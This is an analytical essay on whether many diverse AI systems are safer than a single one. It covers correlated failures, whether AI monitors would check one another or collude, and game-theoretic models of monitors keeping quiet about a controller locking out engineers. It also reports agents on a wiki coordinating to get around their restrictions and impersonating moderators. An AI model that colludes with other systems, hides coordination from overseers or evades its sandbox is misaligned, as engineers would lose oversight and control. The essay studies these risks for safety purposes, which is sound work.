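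One of the questions was how best to end the exploitation of nature and animals, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The researchers prompted the models to take on different roles. Some roles put people first, some balanced the environment against the economy, and some maximised efficiency. The models took turns, and each had a memory of ten comments. A debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes, or when the participants began to repeat themselves. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments in total.

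They also used provocateurs, who tried to change the other participants' minds 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through each debate. The proprietary group's provocateur was a human expert in AI ethics. The open group's provocateurs were two AI models. Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively against putting people first, and TinyLlama proposed extreme solutions such as having AI govern the world to protect the environment.

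The proprietary models rarely changed position, and their comments stayed mostly positive in tone and fell into a few clusters of similar meaning. The open models changed position much more often, and their comments formed over 12 clusters. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the open models' diversity makes an ecosystem more resilient because it keeps the agents from all converging on one harmful view.

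The chart stacks the debates, so its total height adds up the clusters of opinion from different topics. If "over 12" refers to that total, the open models could have averaged little more than one cluster per debate, rather than twelve different opinions in each.

The two groups differed in several ways besides being open or proprietary. The open group had two provocateurs and the proprietary group had one. The analysis included the provocateurs' comments, so an extra participant instructed to be extreme could have added clusters without changing any other participant's views. The open group also had more models, at least seven compared with four. Some of them were specialised for mathematics or programming, and one, TinyLlama, was very small, with only about a billion parameters. Some of the variety may therefore come from weak models going off topic, and not from different values.

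The researchers' index of opinion stability is also a doubtful measure of whether an agent has changed its mind. It gives 40% of the weight to a comment's meaning, 30% to its emotional tone and 30% to its complexity. To measure complexity, the researchers divide the text's binary code into blocks of four bits. There are only sixteen possible blocks, and almost any paragraph of English contains all of them, so this part of the index mostly tracks the comment's length. An agent that repeats its opinion in a shorter and angrier comment can therefore appear to have changed its mind.

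Even if we accept the measurements, they support the pluralist argument less than the paper suggests. Many of the open models moved towards the provocateurs' positions, so the variety of opinion among them did not simply limit the provocateurs' influence. According to Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, the two provocateurs influenced most of the other agents across a wide range of topics, led some to accept or tolerate subversive arguments, and made their positions on subjects such as euthanasia riskier. This looks more like two hostile agents starting to dominate a group than like diversity preventing domination.

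King's College London adds that the rigidity of the proprietary models would make them harder to correct if they were already misaligned. This is a reasonable worry, because the rigidity that protects a model from provocateurs would also protect any bad values it had from criticism. But the experiment didn't test this, since nobody tried to improve a badly misaligned proprietary model. When provocateurs pushed models towards extreme positions, the rigid models did better.

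The largest gap in the evidence is that the results cover only what the agents wrote, although the methods section describes a digital setting with resources, cooperative tasks and potential conflicts. No agent gained control of anything or stopped another from doing so. A language model's arguments for AI government in a debate may not predict whether it would try to bring that about when running a real system, and a polite model may try without first arguing for it. The proprietary models are also more than two years old and far less capable than the agents that people now worry about.

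In the experiment, some small open models were easier to persuade than some larger commercial ones. A test of managed misalignment would have to give one agent a real opportunity to take control and the others the means to stop it. It would then compare groups whose members have different aims with groups whose members share the same aims, keeping the agents' abilities and numbers equal. If the diverse groups stopped more takeovers, that would directly support the third premise.

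### Concentrated power as a danger in itself

Naam prefers many systems mainly because he thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk, even if the AI works exactly as its makers intend. An AI system that perfectly obeyed one government would be more dangerous to the people that government wanted to silence than a system that obeyed it less reliably.

Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at age three. In the interview, he recalls that his father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied only after reading uncensored books in America. But his argument is mainly historical. He attributes some of the last century's greatest catastrophes to one person, government or group holding too much power, and argues that plural societies have done the most for their people's wellbeing and freedom.

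Naam then argues that those who want to give up plurality because AI is exceptionally dangerous should provide extremely strong evidence. In his view, the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments with unproven assumptions, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power.

The history is relevant, and anyone who proposes a singleton should have to explain why it would not become a tyranny. But the record of plural societies comes from humans, who have fairly similar abilities and need one another's labour. Even a dictator needs soldiers and clerks, who can refuse to obey him. There is no historical example of a balance among agents far more intelligent than the people they are meant to serve. There is also now evidence from real AI systems. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company without anyone having told them to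 organise. This is evidence that many AI agents can coordinate in ways their developers didn't intend, though not that extinction is coming.

Rod Deyo, a reader of Naam's essay, objected that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked him to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This objection works against unlimited access to the most dangerous abilities, but less well against having several competing companies with strict safeguards, which is also a form of plurality. Naam accepts that a plural world will have accidents and malicious use, as happened with earlier technologies, but replies that "the very solutions proposed are themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism".

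Other critics reject rule by a single AI even if it would be kind. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a leading AI company who thought permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was the only likely outcome once superintelligence exists. He didn't want this outcome but preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco's AI circles think similarly, and objects that even their optimistic visions leave little room for people to determine their own lives. Zhou (2026) objects to the same kind of vision in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, subtitled "No man is a singleton". One of his examples is the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that, if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit.

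This objection is about self-government, and having more AI systems would not necessarily answer it. If a hundred AIs bargained over how to run the world while people only watched, people would be as powerless as under one AI. The political argument supports having many AIs only if humans hold some of the power. In Naam's version they do by definition, because the people who use the AIs are in charge. It is much less clear that humans would hold power under managed misalignment.

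### The case for one system

The best argument for a single system is that it could end dangerous races between developers. A company that pauses alone expects its rivals to overtake it, but the makers of a single system with no rivals could test it for as long as they needed. The system could also stop anyone else from building an unsafe superintelligence. A group of many AI systems could do this only if enough of its members agreed and acted in time.

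Supporters of a single system can also argue that it requires fewer successes at alignment. If one badly aligned system can do irreversible damage before the others react, every group that builds a system has to align it. With a single system, only one group has to succeed once, and the best researchers can all work on it. Supporters need to claim only that one system with ten years of work behind it would be safer than ten systems with one year each, not that it would be perfect.

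Getting to this position could be dangerous. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on whether aligned AI would be enough to avoid catastrophe, considers how the first powerful system might stop all later ones. If AI improves gradually, the system won't have some extraordinary technology for melting its rivals' chips. It would have to sabotage existing projects through hacking and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate into a nuclear conflict, and the people in charge might not dare to try. A government that expected a rival to attempt this would also have a strong reason to attack first.

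In a comment on the essay, a reader distinguishes ruling the world forever from preventing any other AI from taking it over for the foreseeable future, which may be much easier. A singleton with this narrower aim might block rival superintelligences and leave everything else to people. This is more attractive than a universal ruler, but people would still have to trust it not to do more. A system able to shut down every competing project, including those that governments protect, could probably do a great deal else.

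The main weakness of the case for one system is that it depends on good alignment. If people could be sure that a particular system was aligned, they would have a strong safety argument for letting it stop the race, and the objections would be mostly political. Without that certainty, they would be making a single bet with no chance to correct a mistake. Bostrom's point that neighbours can overtake or replace a failing state matters most in this situation. But the race itself makes alignment worse in a world with many systems, so poor alignment doesn't automatically favour having many.

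Naam's two futures also leave out the possibility that people build neither one superintelligence nor many. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes plans to let AIs take charge, which he and others call handoverism. But he thinks the alternatives people suggest either involve something worse or are so unstable that they would collapse. The only plan he knows of that avoids handing over power and isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligence. His verdict on plural arrangements may be too harsh, but he is right that an argument against a singleton isn't yet an argument for a plural ecosystem.

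Naam said he would reconsider if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk", so his disagreement with many safety researchers is largely factual. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI above 10% could share all his fears about tyranny and still want strict limits on who can build or use the strongest models. But that risk would not justify putting one such model in charge, because the danger that a model could end humanity by itself is as much a reason to deny it supreme power as to keep it from spreading to everyone.

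## Whether different AI systems would fail independently

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assume that agents are independent and have "orthogonal" objectives, meaning that one agent's aims have no bearing on another's. On that basis, they claim that adding agents makes it exponentially less likely that all of them turn harmful. If that claim were right, people could reduce the risk just by adding a few more agents.

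### What independence is worth

Suppose five AI agents help run the grid, and each has a 0.1 probability of turning harmful in the next year. If their failures are independent, the probability that all five turn harmful is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. A sixth agent would make it one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's failures come from a flaw that all five share, such as an error in their training data. The shared flaw makes all five fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The remaining failures are still independent and add almost nothing, so the probability that all five fail is about 0.01, a thousand times higher than before. Adding a hundred more agents with the same flaw would not bring that probability below 0.01.

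| | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents fail | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| At least three of five fail | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| At least one of five fails | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| At least one of fifty fails | 0.995 | 0.992 |

More agents therefore help only if harm requires all, or at least most, of them to fail. If one harmful agent is enough, going from five agents to fifty turns a serious risk into a near certainty, and it hardly matters whether their failures are independent. The exponential formula gives the probability that all the agents turn harmful, but a single harmful agent could become dominant. The formula therefore doesn't support the inference that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues draw from it in their preprint, that diversity "ensures that no single system gains unchecked dominance".

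Their proposal also undermines the formula's main assumption. Managed misalignment relies on agents changing one another's positions, as the provocateurs did in the debate experiment. If one agent can persuade its neighbours, their failures are no longer independent, even if the agents started with nothing in common.

### Programs written by different people

Spare parts protect well against wear because two pumps rarely wear out in the same hour. But as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, redundancy doesn't automatically protect as well against design faults in software. A faulty program fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the fault, and so does every other program with the same fault.

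In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the finished programs vote on each output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of whether such programs fail independently. It used 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After a program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases.

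Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes without talking to one another. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which this happens. About half of the faults involved more than one program. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with the others.

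Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. In their own project, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this project had never tested independence, and that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since found the same dependence in 20 other programs. Some twenty years after the experiment, Cai, Lyu (who had been one of the critics) and Vouk still called the matter debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

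Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on about one case in 1,400, and a group of three failed on about one in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one in a million.

### Programs written by different AI models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, which used 23 models between them and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

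The most common mistake was again in geometry. The specification required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Changing the vendor or the programming language often made no difference. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. This somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs can outvote it. Without that program, single programs averaged about 173 failures per million. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have averaged less than one.

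A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the proportion of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the improvement expected from independence.

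Asking a model to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, hardly affected which tests its programs failed. This suggests that giving copies of one model different instructions, which is partly how the debate experiment created its roles, may add little diversity. Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlap more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. This may be partly an artefact, because their score rises with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same, and they used about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

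### Shared mistakes on other tasks

The pattern also appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

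Two systems can easily give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two students who have never met will often pick the same one. But the reason two systems fail together matters little for safety, because none of the monitors on the grid will stop a bad plan if they all wrongly approve it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Their measure of similarity is

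κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so only agreement beyond that counts. Across 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them.

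They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% correct, compared with 41%). A monitor with this bias would be most lenient towards controllers that make the same mistakes it does.

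If mistakes keep getting more similar as models improve, superintelligent systems would be especially bad at catching one another's errors. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs overlapped less with those of other models, so the trend could depend on the task. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so they can fail together less often even when their errors are much more correlated. For example, two weak models might each be wrong on 40% of questions and both be wrong on 20%, while two strong models might each be wrong on 10% and both be wrong on 8%.

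Several studies have worked out how much a panel of AI judges is worth. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used such a panel to check product data, estimates the effective number of independent votes among n judges as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Its 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent ones. With that correlation, even a million judges would be worth less than 2.8. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten were worth 3.5.

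These correlations are much larger than the one in the five-agent example. There, a tenth of failures were shared, which gave any two agents a correlation of about 0.09 and made a joint failure of all five a thousand times more likely. In *SynthAVE*, even judges from different families had a correlation of 0.34. We can't apply this number directly to the risk of agents turning harmful, because it comes from everyday mistakes, but it makes independence a poor default assumption.

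### Where the shared flaws come from

Some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose two controllers, written by strangers, each fail on 5% of ordinary days and 55% of stormy days, and a tenth of all days are stormy. Each then fails on 10% of days overall, so with independent failures both would fail on 1% of days. In fact both fail on

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325,

or 3.25% of days, because storms are difficult for both. Ron and colleagues credit the general argument to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that separate development doesn't guarantee independence.

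AI developers also have much more in common than strangers do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that two systems will fail independently, because vendors train on overlapping public text, fine-tune or distil from common base models, and test on common benchmarks. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so the new model can pick up the old one's mistakes. If a common benchmark misses a fault, every company that relies on it can miss the same fault.

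Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, share more errors. But these factors explain only part of the overlap. A Google model and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Architecture may matter less than training. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more strongly among models trained to follow instructions, and that switching architectures might not be enough to restore diversity.

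Training methods could spread bad aims in the same way. Any company that rewards models for plans that look reliable risks ending up with models that aim only to look reliable, even if it shares no data with other companies.

Shared suppliers can also cause different systems to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* and reached 29 of them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. An OpenRouter outage would have cut off their access to all 29 at once. Attackers can exploit what systems have in common, for instance by planting false material in text that many developers use, or by finding an input that fools one model and trying it on the rest.

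### What real diversity would require

Systems are less likely to fail together when they have difficulty with different situations. Suppose the company replaces one of its two controllers with one that handles storms well but fails on 55% of heatwave days, which make up another tenth of the year. On all other days it fails 5% of the time. Each controller still fails on 10% of days, but both fail on only 0.75%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes, the theory of N-version programming allows for this if people choose sufficiently different methods.

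A power company that wants two grid controllers unlikely to fail together would have to look at how each was developed. One might learn from decades of grid records and the other from physical simulations. One might be a neural network and the other a conventional program with a proof that it never overloads a line, since an input designed to fool neural networks is unlikely to fool that program. Their makers should not build on the same base model or depend on the same suppliers. The controllers' aims should also differ, and changing a sentence in the prompt is not enough to achieve that. All this is expensive, and the company may have to accept a weaker controller because the best ones on the market are too similar.

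Anyone measuring the diversity of AI systems would then have to check whether the differences matter. Tieman and Markou borrow the ecological concept of response diversity, which means that species doing the same job in an ecosystem react differently to a disturbance. A meadow with ten kinds of pollinating insect isn't safe from drought if drought kills all ten. Similarly, a measure of diversity for AI systems should reflect the particular failure people want to prevent.

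Researchers measured how much two models differ by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts into one file, which is smaller when the answers share more patterns. They then removed the part of the result that depended only on which characters the models used, and kept the part that depended on the characters' order. Pairs that differed more on this measure made fewer shared mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell by about half between the most similar and the most different pairs. Differences in the answers' meaning alone barely predicted shared mistakes, so two models can say very different things and still make the same mistakes.

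This is a promising way to screen models without access to their code, but the relationship is weak. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after accounting for capability and meaning, and even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict. Screening could help the company rule out a bad pair of controllers, but passing the screen wouldn't prove that a pair is good.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify assuming that systems fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that five agents will all fail at once less than once in 100,000 opportunities, a tester would need to observe about 300,000 opportunities without a joint failure. If the agents might turn against people, each opportunity would have to give them a realistic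 chance to do harm, without their recognising it as a test.

### Opinions, errors and goals

Nearly all the evidence on AI so far concerns errors, and the debate experiment measured opinions. Neither kind of study provides the evidence about goals that supporters of managed misalignment need.

Diversity of opinion has benefits, and Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of stomach ulcers. An influential mid-twentieth-century study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, but a few dissenters stuck with the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. In research, one person with the right idea can be enough, because others can test and adopt it. That is a good reason to want AI systems with different ideas, but we can infer little about safety from it, because one system with a bad aim may do damage before anyone else reacts.

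AI systems can also share errors without sharing goals, and vice versa. If the controller built to keep electricity cheap and the one built to keep it clean run on the same base model, they will disagree about coal but still misread the same winter storm. Two controllers from unrelated makers might never make the same technical mistake, yet both might try to avoid being switched off.

This last possibility is the main difficulty with "orthogonal" objectives, because control of the grid is useful for very different aims. If the engineers leave both controllers the same way to take control of it, each has a reason to do so, even if the two have never communicated. That shared opportunity would then be a common cause of their failures, even though their aims are as different as their designers intended.

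To test whether AI agents misbehave independently, researchers could give agents from different makers, with different objectives, the same realistic opportunities to misbehave. They would then count how often several agents misbehave in the same situation and compare this with the number expected from each agent's individual rate, as Knight and Leveson did with their programs. A large excess would mean that the exponential formula fails for goals as well.

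## Whether AI systems would check one another or collude

Two AI systems that never make the same mistake could still agree to do harm together. Suppose the electricity company installs an AI monitor on its grid controller, and the monitor notices that the controller is preparing to lock out the engineers. The monitor could raise the alarm, or it could keep quiet in return for a share of control over the grid. The case for relying on many diverse systems depends on the monitor raising the alarm even if it isn't aligned and doesn't care about the company.

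### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

Many safety researchers have assumed that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, which would make checks and balances among them useless. Drexler disputed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He argues that how easily AI systems can collude depends on circumstances that their designers can choose.

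| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Plans that work even if some refuse | Plans that fail if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | A few limited channels |
| Repeated dealings in which each sees what the others do | One-off decisions that the others can't easily observe |
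| Common knowledge of all this | Little knowledge of the strategic situation |

On the grid, the services that propose switch settings would compete with one another, as would those that look for faults. Separate systems would carry out and monitor whichever plan people chose. The company could keep each model fixed and give it one question at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, so that it couldn't develop cooperation with the others over time. Drexler points out that engineers have ordinary reasons to do most of this, because competing proposals improve quality and fixed models give stable results.

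The number of systems matters only in combination with the other conditions. If a plan needs all twenty systems to keep quiet, and each does so with probability 0.95 independently of the others, the plan stays secret with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the twenty are copies that all decide alike, the probability is 95%. If any ten of them can carry out the plan even when the others object, adding more systems only adds potential conspirators. A lone alarm also helps only if people believe it, so engineers need some way to check which report is right when nineteen systems call a plan safe and one calls it sabotage.

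Drexler accepts that copies of an AI system will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, so he recommends often treating them as a single source of information. He thinks some measures would work even on copies. For example, engineers could save a system's state and run it again offline with different questions, which would make lying risky for the system.

He claims only that some arrangements of untrusted systems resist collusion, so an example of systems colluding doesn't refute him. But a company still has to find such an arrangement and keep it in place when a looser one would be cheaper.

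### Yudkowsky's reply

Replying to Drexler in a 2022 online exchange, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine twenty entities much smarter than people. All twenty do better if they cooperate than if they betray one another, but people have set up the situation in the hope that they will betray one another. Yudkowsky considers it hubris to expect this to work, because the entities can also see that cooperation is better for them and may find a way to achieve it that no human thought of.

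Yudkowsky also sketched how the systems might collude. Each would predict how the others are likely to reason, and would cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People couldn't join such a pact because they can't predict the systems well enough to make their own cooperation conditional in the same way. If they could, he added, they wouldn't need rival AIs, because they could negotiate with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

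Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree more about what people can build than about logic. Yudkowsky accepts that some possible set of twenty superintelligences includes one that would betray the others, but doubts that today's training methods will produce such a set. He also accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks how people could use them to stop somebody else's stronger systems six months later. Drexler replies that people could first use the weaker systems to design and build strong defences.

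Yudkowsky also objected that, even if the systems never collude, AIs that watch one another for deception have to be good at thinking about minds and deception, the last subjects he wants a dangerous system to master. He would rather build one system that thinks about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. This is a real drawback of mutual surveillance, but it may be hard to avoid in any case, because language models have already learned a great deal about deception from human writing, whatever job people give them.

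Drexler also rejects the assumption that the twenty entities would have aims of their own. He argues that a system that only answers questions has no reason to make a deal with the others. This argument applies less to the general agents that companies also sell.

### What a deal between AI systems would require

Systems with different goals can still share an interest. Tossing a coin for control of the whole grid might serve both the controller whose goal is cheap electricity and the one whose goal is clean electricity better than letting the engineers retrain them. Two systems have nothing to gain from cooperating only if their goals are exactly opposed, so that every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Designers could try to create such pairs, but Yudkowsky doubts that training gives anyone enough control over a system's goals. If it did, designers could use that control to align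 a single system.

One of the controllers might instead make a deal with the engineers against the other. This is more likely if it cares a little about people, or if people have something it needs. Yudkowsky's scenario starts with entities much smarter than people, and by then people may have little to offer. Who allies with whom therefore depends partly on how much power people still hold when the systems choose.

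A complicated plan also requires communication, which Drexler would limit by design. But customers want agents that use the internet, where they can leave messages in places nobody thought to watch. In *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects agents to create their own communication systems more often as they become more capable. Even reading every message may not reveal collusion, because research that Großmann cites shows that language models can hide coordination in ordinary-looking text.

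AI systems plotting against their owner would have to trust each other, and they couldn't enforce a deal in court as human business partners can. They might instead inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that serves both their aims. Both methods are hard for the same reason alignment is hard for people, since nobody knows how to read a neural network's aims reliably from its code. If superintelligent systems remain nearly as bad at this as people are, that difficulty will give people some protection from collusion. If they become good at it, they could in principle verify other systems for people too, but people would have to trust their reports.

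Finally, each system must gain less by betraying its partner than by keeping the deal. Suppose the controller and the monitor can lock out the engineers only if both keep quiet. Each values its share of the grid at 6, after allowing for the chance that the plan fails. A system that reports a silent partner receives a reward R, and the company replaces the partner, which gets 0. If both report, both keep their jobs, which each values at 2. The controller's payoff is listed first.

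| | Monitor keeps quiet | Monitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Controller keeps quiet | 6, 6 | 0, R |
| Controller reports | R, 0 | 2, 2 |

If R is 8, the controller does better by reporting, whatever the monitor does. If R is 4, its choice depends on the probability q that it assigns to the monitor keeping quiet. Keeping quiet is then worth 6q to the controller and reporting is worth 4q + 2(1 − q), so it should report only if q is below one half.

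The company can therefore encourage reporting by raising the reward or making the plan less likely to succeed. If the company halved the plan's chance of success, the 6 would fall to 3 and a reward of 4 would be enough. Making success less likely seems more promising against a superintelligence, because a share of the world may be worth more to it than anything people can offer. The monitor must also believe it will get the reward. It may expect the company to retrain it for admitting that it considered a conspiracy, whatever the company has promised.

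Even a reward of 8 for reporting might fail with copies. If two copies know that they will choose alike, they can only get 6 each by keeping quiet or 2 each by reporting, so they keep quiet. Drexler's case for diversity is strongest here, since systems that reason differently can't count on making the same choice. Yudkowsky in effect replies that sufficiently intelligent systems could predict each other well enough to act like copies anyway. This is possible, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has built such systems.

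### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Simple programs can collude without understanding each other. In an experiment published in 2020 by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, learning algorithms colluded when setting prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm tried different prices and learned which ones brought in the most profit over time, with access only to the prices from the previous round. The researchers did not program the algorithms to cooperate or give them a way to send messages.

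In experiments, two pricing algorithms typically ended up with about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make compared with competing firms. When researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other responded with a cut of its own, and both gradually returned to high prices over the following rounds. The algorithms had learned to make undercutting unprofitable by punishing it.

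This result undermines Drexler's optimism, but it equally supports his list of conditions that make collusion easier. The algorithms interacted repeatedly and could see each other's prices, which are two of those conditions. Adding competitors reduced collusion but didn't end it. The extra profit fell to 64% of the cartel level with three algorithms and 56% with four. The algorithms also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, and a company could prevent that learning by using models that don't learn while in use.

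Language models have that kind of knowledge from the start. Sara Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that pricing agents based on language models also set prices above the competitive level. In simulated auctions that Kushal Agrawal and colleagues ran in 2025, sellers based on language models colluded more when they could talk to each other. Raising prices is very different from seizing a power grid, but both experiments show that AI systems competing for the same customers don't necessarily act as rivals.

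### Agreeing to collude and actually colluding

AI agents may agree to collude and then not do it, and they can also collude without saying so. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents said and what they did separately. The agents worked towards a shared score on tasks such as moving patients between hospitals, dividing up software jobs or scheduling meetings. They discussed each task before acting, and in the main experiment two of them also had a secret channel.

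An AI judge read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. To measure action, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, meaning how much better it could have done by acting differently while the others' actions stayed the same. The coalition advantage is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair.

It is positive when the pair does better than everyone else. The researchers tested nineteen models and compared the results with runs that had no secret channel.

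When the researchers did not tell the pair to collude, its advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but the judge's score rose by a point or more in only two. When they told the pair to maximise its joint reward, its advantage rose and the judge's score rose by a point or more in 15 of the 19. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a secret channel.

For the agents without instructions, this conclusion is too strong. If the channel had no effect, each model's advantage would still rise or fall by chance, and eleven or more of the nineteen would rise about a third of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. In one of their examples of unprompted collusion, an agent tells another which job it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague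 would. The result for agents told to favour themselves is much less likely to be chance, but it mainly shows that models follow such instructions.

The more useful finding is that agents planned to collude and then often chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Across models, the judge's score had only a weak, slightly negative relation to the pair's advantage. The company therefore can't assume that a controller that talks about sabotage will go through with it, or that one whose messages look innocent is cooperating with the engineers. It has to watch what the systems do to the grid as well as what they write.

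The damage also depended on which agents colluded. In the hospital task, one agent controlled the shared supplies. When a coalition that included this agent tried to damage the overall result at its own expense, the system's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 in normal operation. Coalitions of ordinary departments usually did less damage because they had less power. One well-placed colluding agent may therefore be more dangerous than several others, which Drexler's emphasis on numbers doesn't account for.

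Coalitions also tried to persuade outsiders, and presenting a bad choice as helpful advice worked most consistently. Claiming authority or offering favours sometimes backfired, because the conspirators all went for the same attractive job and got in each other's way. Designers can limit collusion to some extent, since auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced it.

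But most of the experiments used teams running on a single model, so they don't show whether teams of different models would collude less.

### Messages on an old German wiki

In 2026, AI agents cooperated against their developer's intentions without a researcher setting up a secret channel for them. In one case, described in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026), Sydney Von Arx and colleagues found about 18,000 posts on a German-language programming wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. People had edited the wiki only about twenty times in a decade.

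The agents were doing timed research tasks, usually five questions in a row. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. On 24 May they began posting lists of useful links on the wiki, and in mid-June they started writing to each other directly. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Willison, a software developer who summarised the timeline, counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 names.

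The agents also adapted to opposition. When one noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Some agents impersonated the moderators. The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, probably because OpenAI intervened, apart from a few edits in early July. Fortune (2026) later reported that researchers had found similar activity on more websites, before and after these dates.

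Von Arx and colleagues say the agents colluded, meaning that they worked together to do better on their task in ways OpenAI hadn't wanted. That is a fair use of the word, but it doesn't imply a plot against humanity. Von Arx and colleagues could see only what the agents posted, not their private reasoning, which limits what anyone can infer about motives. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that calling such agents "rogue" treats them too much like people. For the company's purposes, the label matters less than the fact that agents that were supposed to work under restrictions found a place to talk and helped each other get around them.

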